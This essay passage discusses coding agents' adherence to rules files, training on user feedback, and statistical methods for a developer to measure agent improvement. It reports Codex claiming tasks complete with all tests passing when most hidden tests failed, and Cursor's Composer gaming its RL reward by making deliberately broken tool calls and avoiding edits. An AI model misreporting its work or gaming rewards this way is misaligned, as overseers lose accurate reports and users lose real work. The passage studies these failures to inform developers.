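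*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) used a similar marker comment in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. Agents never added the comment without the rule. Compliance didn't measurably depend on whether the file had 25 or 500 lines, where the rule appeared in the file, whether the instructions were split across files, or whether another file contradicted the rule.

Compliance did fall as a session produced more code. The odds that a function had the marker fell by about 5.6 per cent with each further function. If an agent complied 90 per cent of the time on the first function, a steady decline at that rate would bring compliance to 79 per cent by the sixteenth. The actual decline was uneven and varied by task, and McMillan noticed it only during the analysis. Still, it is a reason to check a long job at the end, even if the agent followed the rules at the start.

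### When more rules make things worse

McMillan's result suggests that a long file doesn't by itself make an agent ignore a simple rule, but the experiment measured compliance with only one rule, so it doesn't show that an agent can follow 500 lines of demanding ones. Following rules also takes extra computation. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 used about 20 per cent more reasoning tokens with developers' files than without them.

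Rules do more harm when they add requirements that don't fit the task. Dhuri gave four agents a 278-word file of rules. One rule was to add idempotency keys, which are labels that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, and another was to do exactly what the task asked. The two rules unintentionally conflicted on these tasks. Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests moved by less than 2.5 points. Codex added the keys, and its score fell from 99.0 to 67.7 per cent. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, when fewer than half of the hidden tests did. The tests it referred to, including ones it had written, did pass.

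The 11 failures came from only four small projects, and Dhuri assumed in the tests that the task should take precedence. Someone more concerned about duplicate payments might have judged Codex's choice correct. That ambiguity makes such a rule risky in a file that applies to every task. A developer who once had a double charge may write "always add idempotency keys" and later find them on a page that only displays orders. A narrower rule, such as "Payment requests must carry an idempotency key", avoids this.

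Putting a rule in a file can also give developers false confidence that agents will follow it. In the study of contribution policies, agents never followed rules that told them to refuse a task or hand it over to a person. Quoting the ban in the prompt changed this for only one of four agents, which refused in 10 per cent of runs.

### Training on usage and complaints

Developers' corrections can also reach future sessions through the company that trains the model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how the coding-tool company Cursor does this with reinforcement learning (RL). Cursor serves a version of its model Composer to users, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs its usual evaluations and releases the new version. Each cycle takes about five hours.

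Jackson and colleagues report that with this method the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, but they don't give sample sizes or margins of error. Cursor had earlier trained Tab, its code-completion model, on live use. Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the new Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate, so some corrections may lead a model to do less.

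Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. This habit is the opposite of the guessing that agents may learn from benchmarks that never reward a question.

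Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each trick shows up as a fault that Cursor can fix. This is convincing for faults that users notice. But an edit can stay in the code because nobody read it, and a user who doesn't know about a double charge won't complain. Most feedback arrives within an hour, too soon to reflect problems that appear a month later.

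Training on pooled signals also favours what most users want. If most people who ask for pagination are happy with infinite scroll, training on their reactions could make the shop developer's problem worse. Cursor says it is exploring models tailored to particular organisations, which might help. Until such models are available, she needs her own rule, even if the company learns from her complaints.

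### Who adapts to whom

Developers also adapt by learning which words get results, but a new model can make that knowledge useless. In Tsuchida and colleagues' experiment, a rule that began with "Never" worked in 70.7 per cent of sessions with Opus 5 and 17.3 per cent with Sonnet 5, in the same harness.

Wang and colleagues argue that users now do most of the adapting, by learning to phrase requests in ways that agents understand. They want agents to adapt instead, by modeling their users and carrying lessons from one session to the next. They also warn that if researchers leave this work to product teams, habits may form that are hard to undo.

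It can be reasonable to accept some of this work. People adapt to every tool, and typing a clear sentence is often easier than waiting for a better model. *SPEAR* treats such adaptation as useful when it brings people's expectations closer to what the system does, but doesn't count it as alignment in itself. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes alignment as a loop in which both sides change, and draws attention to who notices and repairs mistakes.

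Some of what a developer learns also stays useful longer than the rest. Giving a purpose and a worked example would help a human colleague and will probably help the next model too. But if she learns that one model responds better to "Add" than to "Never", she may have to replace that knowledge within months. Wang and colleagues' complaint is strongest for this second kind of learning, because every user has to relearn it after each release. Users can also adapt by lowering their standards, and then they stop complaining even though the agent is no better.

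### Measuring one's own gap

A developer can test whether her changes are working by counting the turns in which she pushes back. Suppose she pushed back in 60 of 200 turns before she rewrote her rules file and in 45 of 200 afterwards. Her rate fell from 30 to 22.5 per cent, a drop of 7.5 points. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of turns, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference is

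1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂) = 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/200 + 0.225 × 0.775/200) ≈ 0.086

The margin of error is about 8.6 points, so the result is consistent with anything from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 1, and does not yet establish a fall. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of the size she observed, she would need about 540 turns before the change and 540 after.

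Even this is too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the turns are independent. If the agent misreads a task, she may push back five times in one session over a single mistake. The usual correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *m* is the number of turns per session and ρ measures how similar turns in the same session are. With 10 turns per session and a modest ρ of 0.1, the margin grows to 11.8 points, and her 200 turns are equivalent to about 105 independent ones. It is simpler to calculate one rate for each session and compare those rates.

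The rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to the agent. She may have had easier tasks, or stopped reading the changes so closely. Her standards may also have changed. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes research on "criteria drift", in which people's standards change as they see more of a model's output. A developer who has just learned to look for new libraries may complain about them more often, even if the agent is adding fewer of them.

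Rerunning saved tasks avoids most of these problems. For each task, she saves the original request, the state of the project at the time and a fixed definition of success, such as "page links, no new library, existing tests pass". She reruns the set after each model change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends also recording the versions of the rules file and the task set, so that she knows what she is comparing. She should change one thing at a time, because if she changes the model and the rules file together, she can't tell which one made the difference.

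With 20 saved tasks, she only needs to look at those whose result changed. If six changed, all from failure to success, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about 3 per cent of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). If six improved and one got worse, chance would produce a result at least this one-sided about 12 per cent of the time, so the evidence is weak. Adding tasks generally helps more than repeating the same ones, since a few tasks may not represent her work. But a few repeats help separate a real change from the randomness of a single run.

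The same set can show which rules a new model no longer needs, and deleting those lowers the cost of every later session.
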